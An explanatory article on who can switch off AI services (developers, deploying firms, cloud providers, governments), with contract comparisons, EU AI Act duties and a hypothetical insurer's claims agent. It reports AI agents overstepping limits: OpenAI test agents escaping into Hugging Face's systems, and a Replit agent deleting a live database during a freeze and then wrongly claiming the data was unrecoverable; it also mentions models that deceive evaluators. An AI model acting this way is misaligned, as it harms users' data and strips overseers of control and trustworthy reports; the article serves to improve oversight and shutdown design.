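# Who can switch off an AI system: developers, deploying firms, cloud providers or governments

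## The layers of an AI service and what each can stop

An AI service is a product or process that relies on a trained AI model running on somebody's computers. Several parties are usually involved in providing one. The company that trained the model may have nothing to do with the product, the firm that sells the product may own no computers, and all of them operate under the laws of one or more states. Each party can stop some of the service, and it is a practical question which of them should have the authority to do so. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a US export-control order led the developer Anthropic to switch off two of its Claude models.

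### From the chip to the user

The lowest layer is hardware. Companies such as Nvidia design the processors that run large models, and TSMC and others manufacture them. The processors go into data centres that need a lot of electricity. A firm without its own data centre rents computing from a cloud provider, the largest of which are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Nearly all AI deployments depend on such companies for computing, storage and networking, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

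The model is the layer above the machines. The developer is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference. Many developers keep the weights to themselves and sell inference through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model someone else runs. Customers can also buy access through a third-party model platform, a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock that sells other companies' models. Some developers publish their weights instead. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on machines they own or control, which is called self-hosting.

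The deploying firm builds a model into its own product or work. It supplies the orchestration, the software that determines when to call the model, which tools to provide, and what to do with the answer. An agent is a system in which this software lets a model carry out a task over many steps with little human involvement, using tools such as a database or an e-mail account. A workload consists of the model calls, the software around them, and any queued or scheduled tasks that run for one purpose. The top layer is the users, who may be the firm's customers or its own staff.

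One firm often operates at several of these layers, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which extracted a network of about 9,700 organisations from some 13,000 public documents. A cloud provider, for example, may also train models and sell applications. A supplier's decisions affect everyone who depends on it, directly or indirectly, down to the end user. However, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that each party controls different components, often without seeing what the others' components or the whole system are doing.

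Powerful AI systems run across many machines, so there is no single plug to pull, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study, lists six places where someone could halt an agent at work: the model, the connections to tools and services, the server that runs the deploying firm's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. A halt at any one of them is partial. If the model stops answering, instructions it has already issued may still go through. If the agent loses one tool, its program may try another. If the program's server is shut down, someone can start the program again elsewhere. Cutting the power doesn't undo what the agent has already done in other people's systems, and it may corrupt the logs of those actions.

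Stopping an AI system is not always hard. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, considers a local cut-off technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but a worldwide one almost impossible.

### Right, means and knowledge

The phrase "holding the switch" runs three things together. A party may have the legal right to stop a service, under a contract, a statute or a court order. It may have the technical means, a control that actually works on the part in question. Or it may have the knowledge that the service is doing harm and ought to stop. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, call the party with the means the "intervention owner", and note that this may be someone other than the technology's developer or owner. (Perez splits knowledge in two: what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge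 counts in deciding on one.)

The company best placed to stop an AI system may not know that it needs stopping. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Perez's account, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could only defend its own systems, while OpenAI, which was best placed to halt the agents at their source, apparently learned what they had done after Hugging Face had detected the attack.

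The obvious obstacle to shutting off an AI system's electricity is legal authority. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. Cutting grid power is also less reliable than it looks. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

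Perez has tried to count which element is usually missing. Two language models from different laboratories classified 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 per cent of them nobody stopped the system. In 632 incidents a stop was possible but did not happen, and 506 of those lacked legal authority. For physical harms and for agents, the gap was mostly technical. The figure of 506 needs some caution because Perez treated deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, and concedes that a reader who gives more weight to the difficulty of screening such material in advance would count many of them as technical.

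A party can have all three and still not act. Perez recounts an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, although anyone could have pressed the marked stop button beside them. Companies have a further reason to hesitate because, as Vermeer told Hall, shutting down a system hurts their operations and competitive position.

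### Speed, completeness, precision and restoration

Switches can be compared on four measures. Speed is the time from the decision to stop until the stop takes effect. It excludes the time spent noticing the harm and getting permission, which may well be longer. Completeness is the share of a workload, including copies and fallbacks, that the switch stops. Precision is how well the switch avoids stopping what did not need to stop. Ease of restoration is how quickly and fully the service can return, which depends partly on who must agree to it.

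It is hard to stop an AI system completely without disrupting anything else. Feldgoise and colleagues note that disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting a data centre, and broader actions may do more collateral damage. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, which addresses financial firms, describes how closing a data centre could interrupt other customers' trading, settlement and compliance systems. The closure might also fail to stop the target, since a service spread over several regions can move its traffic to another. Stopping only the offending workload does less damage, but the operator must know where it runs, which tools it can call and what depends on it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with agents, where a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks if the records of what an agent has started are incomplete.

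### An insurer's claims agent

Insurance is a convenient example because insurers already automate much of the work. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7 per cent of the company's German pet-insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, and that customers with simple claims were paid within a few hours. In Australia, Allianz uses seven agents on claims for food that spoils in power cuts. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* says that one of these agents works out the amount, and Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz* explains that a human claims professional still authorises the payment. Allianz is also developing claims agents with Anthropic, so in that case the deploying firm and the developer are separate companies.

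A hypothetical insurer goes further and lets its agent pay small claims without asking anyone. The orchestration software runs on machines that the insurer rents from a cloud provider. To read a claim, the software uses the same provider's model platform to call a model developed by a separate company. If that model fails to answer, the software sends the request to another developer's model through that developer's own API. Approved claims go into a queue on the rented machines. Every hour, a scheduled job empties the queue and instructs a payments company to pay, using credentials (digital keys) that the insurer has given the agent. Some instructions carry a future date, and the payments company holds those until then.

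The cloud provider can block one model on its platform, or close the insurer's account (account termination), which ends access to everything the insurer runs under it.

| Holder | What it can cut | What keeps running afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the first model | Supply of that model, though on a platform it may need the operator's help | The second model takes over; the queue and the hourly payments continue |
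| Cloud provider, through its model platform | The insurer's access to the first model | The second model takes over, since the insurer reaches it elsewhere; the queue and the payments continue |
| Cloud provider, through account termination | The rented machines, and with them the orchestration software, the queue and the platform access | Future-dated payments at the payments company; any standby copy of the agent on another provider's machines; the credentials, which stay valid |
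| Insurer | The orchestration software, both model connections, the queue and the credentials | Future-dated payments, unless the insurer cancels them separately; both models, for their other customers |
| Payments company | New and future-dated payments under the agent's credentials | The agent goes on assessing claims and adding to the queue |
| Government | Whatever it can lawfully order one of these parties to cut | Anything the order leaves out, and anything that parties beyond its jurisdiction run |

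The middle column does not include money that has already reached a claimant, because switching off the system at any layer would not return it. The insurer can still ask for it back.

### Stopping a model and stopping a workload

Suppose the developer of the first model withdraws it at noon. Requests to it begin to fail at once. Moments later the second model is reading the claims, and at one o'clock the scheduled job pays whatever is in the queue. To the developer, the stop looks complete because its model no longer answers anyone, but the insurer is still paying claims. The insurer's setup is in line with advice from the consultancy Gartner, which tells firms to design their systems so that business processes do not collapse when a vendor goes offline.

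Stopping a model and stopping a workload are different acts, and the right one depends on where the fault lies. If a defect in the first model leads it to approve forged invoices, withdrawing that model may be the right response, and the fallback means that honest customers still get their money. If the orchestration software submits every claim twice, changing the model makes no difference. The technical reason, according to Perez, is that a model that "sends" an e-mail only produces a request to send one, and a conventional program with access to the account carries it out. Revoking that program's credentials or closing its account will stop it, whatever the model produces.

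The insurer can reach most of the workload, but it may wrongly believe that it has stopped the agent. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents and found that the controls for pausing, cancelling or timing out a run did not reliably prevent further actions in any of them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that apparent signs of a successful stop prove little. A remote system that acknowledges a cancellation has accepted or attempted the request, but the underlying work may still finish. A process exiting shows only that this process has ended. A revoked credential no longer works, but credentials derived from it may still work, and a job that another company's system accepted earlier may still run.

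In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action scheduled before the stop still took effect when the operator only cancelled the task. The action failed once the operator had also withdrawn the underlying authority and set a block at the receiving system. Withdrawing the authority without the block was not enough. Zhu and Wang designed this handful of runs to expose the mechanism, so the results don't show how common the problem is. They do suggest that the insurer should have the payments company refuse the agent's credentials and cancel the future-dated payments, whatever the insurer's own software reports about the agent.

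The order of steps can matter as well. *Safe AI Evaluation* gives the example of a task that starts when an agent's regular signal stops. Stopping the agent would trigger the task, so the operator has to disable the task first.

People disagree about who should control these switches. Some would leave control with the developer, which can withdraw a model from all its customers. Others prefer the deploying firm, which runs the workload and can shut it down one part at a time. There is also a case for the cloud provider, whose machines run the software and often the model. Some want governments to be able to order any of these companies to act, and some want services that no foreign company or state can cut off.

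## The case for the model developer

Supporters of leaving the switch with the developer first point out that it receives requests from every customer of its API, whereas a deploying firm sees only its own traffic. The developer can therefore notice a pattern across accounts that look harmless individually. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges, activity that an ordinary customer would have had no way to detect.

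Supporters of developer control also argue that a developer serving a model from its own machines can restrict it for every customer there at once. Because the developer trained and tested the model, it can judge better than a buyer whether a strange answer is a fluke or a defect that will turn up elsewhere. It can also retrain the model, which an API customer usually cannot do in any depth.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) turns this case into a plan. It assumes that testing before release will miss some dangers, because users invent new uses, researchers find ways to get more out of a released model, and a deceptive model might behave well only during testing. A developer therefore needs ways to restrict a model after release. Drawing heavily on an earlier list by Shevlane and colleagues, the paper sorts these "deployment corrections" into five groups: restrictions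 on particular users, caps on how often they may call the model, limits on its capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown.

The scheme has so many steps because shutdown can break customers' products, and a developer with no milder option may hesitate to act at all. A developer can also combine steps, for example by cutting off the general public while keeping emergency services connected through a list of approved customers. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adopts the same scheme and notes that it depends on thresholds for acting and on continuous logging and monitoring.

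### From a rate limit to a withdrawn model

The mildest measure is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a customer may send in a given time. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly cap, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the lower cap for everyone except approved safety-critical customers and keeps it for several months while it identifies the culprits. For the hypothetical insurer, a cap would slow the reading of claims or send the excess to the second model, but payments already in the queue would still go out on the hour.

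A developer can also block one type of request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model and told the user so. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model still answered requests about building frontier AI systems, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness and without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and by the next day the company had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible.

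Blocking one type of request has the advantage of leaving the rest of the workload running. A hidden block, which returns a weakened answer, creates a problem for whoever operates the workload. Fallback software normally switches models when a request fails, but a weakened answer doesn't look like a failure, so the software would use it.

Revoking an API key, which identifies a customer's software to the developer, cuts off whatever uses that key. The customer's other keys still work, and the customer can often create a replacement unless the developer also blocks the account. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 lets it take similarly narrow action against individual users. It may ask the customer to suspend an offending user, and may do so itself if the customer fails to act promptly.

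Suspending a whole organisation is much blunter. On 17 April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, and more than 60 employees lost access to Claude, along with their integrations and conversation histories. Anthropic's e-mail, reproduced in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, attributed the decision to "a high volume of signals" pointing to breaches of its Usage Policy, but did not say which rule Belo had broken. It also said that Anthropic's staff had reviewed the signals. Access came back after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, wrote that it had apparently been a false positive. If so, human review did not catch the error. The reports do not mention any interruption to Belo's own service.

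Banning accounts for deliberate misuse can take days. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that had used Claude against about thirty organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company said it banned the group's accounts over ten days as it identified them. Banned users can also return through new accounts. In its February 2026 accusation, Anthropic described networks that replaced each account it closed with a new one. Closing an account also doesn't recover what the attacker has already stolen or remove what they have installed.

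A developer can also cut off a whole class of customers. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they were more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in countries it does not serve, including China. The rule applied wherever the subsidiary operated, and Anthropic set no end date. The *Financial Times* reported that it took effect immediately. A firm that lost access to Claude could still turn to another developer or to an open-weight model.

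Withdrawing a model is the last step. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish taking it off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying it, and forbidding its return until an independent review approves. In two early cases they cite, Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that thousands of products call every minute is a much harder decision, and those products may keep running on a substitute anyway, as the insurer's would.

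### What developers may do, and what they promise

O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to write these powers into their contracts, and the large developers have done so. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's May 2025 agreement and Google's general API terms (2021), which Gemini customers must also accept.

| Developer | Grounds for suspension | Notice of suspension | Ending the contract |
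|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk to the service; a breach of its policies or restrictions; a legal bar; "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services"; loss of a supplier it needs | "reasonable efforts to provide written notice" | 30 days' notice without cause; at once if the law forbids the service |
| OpenAI | A legal requirement; a breach of the agreement or policies; a security emergency | "reasonable efforts to notify Customer" first, but "without prior notice to the extent reasonably necessary" | Mainly for a serious breach that the customer fails to cure within 30 days |
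| Google | A reasonable belief that the customer is violating the terms | "without notice" | "for any reason and at any time" |

OpenAI's successor agreement, dated 1 January 2026, has three broadly similar grounds for suspension, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-generated summary from ConductAtlas.

Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore suspend a customer much faster than they would normally end a contract, while Google can do either at any moment. Anthropic does not promise that its notice will come before the suspension, and one of its grounds for suspension, cost, is unrelated to safety. OpenAI comes closest to the graduated approach because it promises reasonable efforts to "narrowly tailor" a suspension to the security emergency that prompted it.

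These clauses permit a developer to stop. A promise to stop would most naturally appear in its safety framework, the document that explains how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, contained a fairly direct promise that if a model had crossed a danger threshold and Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place, even temporary ones, it would replace the model with a weaker one. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The developer itself decides whether such a condition is met, and it would lose revenue by stopping.

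### Revenue and rivals

Developers earn money while a model is on, which is the obvious objection to giving them the switch. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a developer that withdraws a model risks losing reputation and income, may face lawsuits, and may lose customers to a less careful competitor. They expect the pressure to keep models running to grow as more customers use them for more sensitive work. In response, they propose steps milder than withdrawal, along with outside help through regulation, industry standards or financial incentives. They also want developers to arrange fallbacks for customers in advance, so that stopping a model does less damage.

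Developers have sometimes given up revenue. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the September 2025 ownership rule would cost the company sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. But the rule also kept a product away from potential competitors, which Anthropic gave as one of its reasons, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems. When the customer is small, a developer may even have a financial incentive to suspend it. Suspending Belo for fifteen hours cost Anthropic almost nothing in fees, while leaving a real abuser connected could have been expensive. A developer may therefore suspend a small firm too quickly but take too long to withdraw its best-selling model.

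The second objection is that a developer can use the switch against competitors. In early June 2025 Varun Mohan, then chief executive of the coding-tool company Windsurf, wrote that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 family with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred lasting partners. Windsurf kept running on other developers' models, and its users could still reach Claude with their own API keys. Direct access returned about six weeks later, after a different company, Cognition, bought Windsurf.

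Two months after the Windsurf cut, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations and benchmarking. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product. OpenAI bars the use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) also prohibit developing models that compete with its own. A deploying firm whose product comes to resemble its supplier's could therefore be in breach.

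The covert limit in Fable 5 drew the same complaint from people who care about safety. Goldman reports that Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to avoid speeding up the actors most willing to break its terms.

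A supplier is ordinarily free to choose its customers, and Windsurf had other models available. The speed of Anthropic's retreat over Fable 5 also suggests that public criticism can restrain a developer, although someone first had to find the relevant paragraph in a 319-page document. These points don't answer the objection, because a developer's knowledge of its model is a good reason to let it stop dangerous use but has no bearing on whether it should cut off a competitor, and the customer can't always tell which it has done.

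### Mistaken suspensions and weak appeals

Belo could formally appeal only through an online form. It regained access after Molina's complaint had spread widely on X, and Tom's Hardware could not tell whether Anthropic had corrected the mistake on its own or because of the bad publicity. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database with partly machine-written text, classes the suspension as a malfunction that caused material harm.

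Firms without a public following may wait longer. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unconfirmed account by an anonymous poster, alpinisme, describes a ban the same month at an agricultural technology company with about 70 users. Each user received an email that looked like a personal ban, and the company worked out on its internal chat that everyone had lost access. It was still waiting for an answer a day later.

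Other developers make such mistakes too. OpenAI has acknowledged on its status page that a fault wrongly suspended some users' accounts, which the company then restored. On Google's developer forum, a reply to vrbarros in *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist* announced a "system-wide automated unban" for users of Google's coding tool Antigravity. Neither these notices nor a handful of complaints can show how often any developer wrongly suspends accounts.

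The contracts offer little help to a firm that needs its service back the same day. Anthropic excludes liability for any loss that a suspension causes. A customer with a dispute must first try to settle it informally, and either side can go to arbitration only after 45 days. The customer can seek an injunction sooner, but Belo's outage lasted only 15 hours. Suspended OpenAI users have been able to appeal since November 2023, according to Open Terms Archive's *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (2023), but an appeal is of limited use to a business unless OpenAI answers quickly.

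Developers can reply that they sometimes have to act without warning, since a warning gives an attacker time to finish the job or move elsewhere. That justifies a sudden suspension in an emergency, but it doesn't explain why an organisation should lose every account over signals it can't identify, or why the appeal should be slow once the danger has passed. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes a gentler process for its Vertex AI platform. Staff may review a flagged prompt and ask the customer about it, and Google may suspend the customer if they don't deal with the problem, or if the abuse is severe or repeated.

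### Traffic and copies out of reach

The same Google Cloud document weakens the claim that developers see everything. Google logs prompts for abuse monitoring on Vertex AI only for customers on its standard terms who don't pay by invoice, and even they may apply to opt out. Invoiced customers are often large businesses, so the exemption may cover some of the heaviest users. Customers have good reason to want the exemption, since their prompts can contain trade secrets or personal data, but it leaves the developer with less evidence for deciding when to use its switch. Developers can even fail to notice their own activity, as OpenAI's July 2026 incident showed.

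Copies on other people's machines are harder to switch off. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their scheme because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable". A developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone stop running the old one. The developer may also lack direct control over a model on a customer's isolated system, such as Claude on classified US government networks.

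O'Brien and colleagues say that developers should keep control over access to their models and take particular care when a partner holds the weights. That would preserve a developer's ability to shut its models off, but it would also make every customer dependent on the developer. It would not give the developer control over models whose weights belong to someone else. In another of their scenarios, a rival's leaked model helps attackers get past the filters on a well-guarded commercial model. The commercial model's developer withdraws it from all customers, but the leaked model stays in circulation.

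## The case for the deploying firm

The main argument for leaving the switch with the deploying firm is that the firm can judge what a sudden stop would break. An insurer that uses an agent to handle claims, for example, has the queue, the schedule and the record of which claims the agent has read, approved or paid, and its staff know which customers are waiting for money. A developer that withdraws the model cannot see what its customers' software was doing at that moment. The deploying firm can also stop both the agent's actions and the model behind them.

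The deploying firm can also switch off only part of the system. An insurer can let the agent keep reading claims but have a person approve each payment, as Allianz already does for spoiled-food claims in Australia. Or it can stop the agent from handling storm damage claims while letting it continue with vet bills.

### Stopping the claims agent

Suppose a claims handler notices at 11:50 that the agent has approved the same forged invoice for several customers. The next payment run is at noon, so the insurer first pauses the hourly job and the queue. It keeps the queued claims because most of them are probably genuine.

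The insurer then closes both routes to a model, so the software has no fallback. Next, the insurer withdraws the agent's credentials for the payments company, the customer database and the e-mail account. It also asks the payments company to refuse those credentials and cancel the future-dated payments.

After the stop, the insurer hands the unfinished claims to its staff. Some are waiting for a decision, and others have been approved but not paid. Claims are harder to handle if the system was stopped after making a payment but before recording it. The insurer's records show these claims as unpaid, so staff have to check them against the payments company's records, or some customers will be paid twice.

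An outside party would struggle with this last step because it depends on knowing what each record means. But the insurer also needs enough staff to do it. Allianz's German pet-insurance business automates half of all its claims, and switching the system off completely would send those claims to people who have not been processing them.

### What EU law asks of the deploying firm

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which cover listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they run. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that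 brings it to a halt "in a safe state". An agent that halts between making a payment and recording it would arguably not be in a safe state.

Article 14 provides the stop button, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duty to use it. A deploying firm must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If the firm has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the supplier or distributor and the regulator. After a serious incident, it must tell the supplier immediately, and then the regulator. Banks and insurers can meet the Act's duty to monitor a system by following the governance rules of financial law. The exception mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend appears to apply to them too.

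Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said one reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

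The hypothetical insurer would probably escape both duties even then. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk. They leave out software that checks whether a claim is valid or calculates the payout, even though they acknowledge that the outcome may affect what a customer gets from a health policy. Car and home insurance fall outside this category. A program would therefore need a stop button if it set life-insurance premiums but not if it turned down hospital bills. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

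### A health department and a deleted database

In 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services cut off its employees' access to Claude. President Trump had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company and the Defense Department failed to agree on how the military could use its models. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes the e-mail to staff. From that day employees could not log in to Claude through the department's main system and had to move their work to other approved tools. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini stayed available.

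This stop was quick and left Anthropic's other customers alone, but it was incomplete. Just after the e-mail, an employee of the Food and Drug Administration, which belongs to the department, could still reach Claude through Elsa, the agency's own AI platform. According to a banner on an internal website, Gemini would become Elsa's main model, but both would stay available for the time being. This did not defy Trump, who had given agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's tools. But if the department had needed to stop Claude everywhere that day, for instance because of a dangerous fault, it would have had to know about Elsa.

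This case is weak evidence about the department's judgement, because the department acted on a political decision and had not found anything wrong with Claude. But it complicates the claim that the deploying organisation knows what it will lose by stopping a system. The employee told NOTUS that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts" to train reviewers, and doubted that Gemini could do the same scientific work. The order came from the chief information officer's office, and the person who gives such an order may not know what others in the organisation know.

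In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Although he had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It then generated a message incorrectly stating that he could not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it himself.

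The freeze appears to have been an instruction to the agent that nothing outside the model enforced. The agent still had access to the live database, so the deletion went through. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post that NDTV reproduced, and said the company had begun separating test databases from live ones automatically. Replit also worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. Separating the databases is the stronger remedy for this fault because it does not rely on the model following an instruction.

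Replit made these changes because it ran the agent's software. Lemkin was its customer, though he knew better than anyone that nothing should be changing that day. Many other firms have agents that work on their data but run on a supplier's orchestration. According to Nikki Bhargava, a Reed Smith lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, some of these firms now ask for a contractual right to stop the agent, without waiting for the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill aimed mainly at large developers. A firm that buys its agents this way without such a right has a weaker claim to hold the switch than the insurer, which built its own.

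### How many firms could do it

The largest recent survey of how quickly people could halt an AI system because of a security incident comes from ISACA, an association for people who work in fields such as IT security and audit. It polled more than 3,400 of them worldwide in 2026. ISACA reported that 56 per cent did not know, 32 per cent believed they could do it within 60 minutes and 7 per cent thought it would take longer. The share who did not know was slightly higher in Europe, at 59 per cent of 681 respondents, while 21 per cent there said half an hour or less, according to Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down*.

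Few of the respondents' employers have checked these beliefs. Only 12 per cent of respondents told ISACA that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Even if all of them were among the 32 per cent who expect to stop a system within the hour, at least a fifth of all respondents expect to do so without a regularly tested process.

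The 56 per cent figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. An auditor who answered "don't know" may work at a firm whose operations team can switch the system off. The question was also about AI systems in general, and a chatbot is easier to switch off than an agent with a payments queue. It was about security incidents too, and a firm may respond differently to an agent that is only making mistakes.

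A smaller survey by Kiteworks, which sells data-security software and so has an interest in the result, covers agents specifically. Kiteworks' *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* reports that 21 per cent of organisations can automatically terminate a misbehaving agent's access. The figure comes from 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, nearly all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, according to Kiteworks' *Data Security & Compliance Risk* (2026). The insurer's staff did not need an automatic cut-off at ten to twelve, and some of the other 79 per cent can presumably stop an agent by hand. Neither survey had anyone stop a system, so the true share could be higher or lower than either suggests.

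### Agents that nobody has listed

A firm can't stop an agent it doesn't know it has. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by the security company Zenity, 54 per cent of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. Only 15 per cent said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Bhargava says that large companies do not always know when a supplier has switched on an AI feature in software they already use.

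Old agents are a problem too. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes "retirement debt", meaning agents that stay in place after anyone needs them and keep their permissions and credentials. In a 1Password survey of 1,000 security and engineering professionals at large US firms, summarised in Kiteworks' *AI Agents Now Touch Twice the Data Anyone Approved*, 40 per cent of developers gave agents access that stayed live after the task ended. The insurer could stop its claims agent and still have last year's trial version connected to the same payments account.

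All this weakens the deploying firm's claim to superior knowledge, but it doesn't mean anyone else knows more. A developer may see requests made with an API key but can't tell that the insurer has forgotten the key. The remedy is mostly routine work inside the firm, such as keeping a register of agents, naming an owner for each, and setting expiry dates for credentials.

### When the loss falls on someone else

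Deploying firms, like developers, benefit from leaving a system on. Bhargava advises companies to work out how to intervene without "completely" debilitating technology they have paid for. This is sensible advice, but having paid for a system also tempts a firm to leave it on.

The firm's temptation to leave a faulty agent running depends on who loses money. If the claims agent pays forged invoices, the insurer bears the loss and will want to stop the agent before the noon run. If the agent wrongly rejects genuine claims, the insurer saves money, and the customers who could report the fault may assume that the refusal was correct. The insurer may take weeks to notice, and then decide that the evidence is weak. A legal duty to suspend would be most useful here, but the Commission's draft does not apply it to claims agents. Insurance supervisors may have other rules to apply, and the firm also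 risks its reputation, but both take effect more slowly than switching the agent off.

Stopping the system at one firm also leaves the same fault running elsewhere. If the first model approves forged invoices for this insurer, it may well do so for others, and they will go on paying until each discovers the problem. Within days of the Replit deletion, Vanlightly came across a similar case, in which Google's Gemini CLI coding agent had deleted a user's files. Replit's new safeguards could not have helped that user, who was running another company's tool. The two agents may not have shared a defect, however, so the comparison is only partial.

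Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the firm to tell the supplier as well as stop using the system. The supplier can then warn its other customers or withdraw the system, so the deploying firm's knowledge is most useful when it reaches a party that can stop the system for more users. For uses outside the high-risk category, whether the firm tells the supplier depends on the contract or on goodwill.

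### Planning for a supplier's disappearance

Firms also have to prepare for shutdowns they did not choose. After Anthropic took two Claude models offline in June 2026, IANS's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026) advised companies to design their applications so they could change models without major rework, add the loss of a model to their emergency planning, and find out which of their software suppliers rely on the same model. George Gerchow, an IANS adviser, pointed out that five or six suppliers may depend on a single model, so one suspension affects them all at once. A firm's fallback would also fail if it ran on the withdrawn model.

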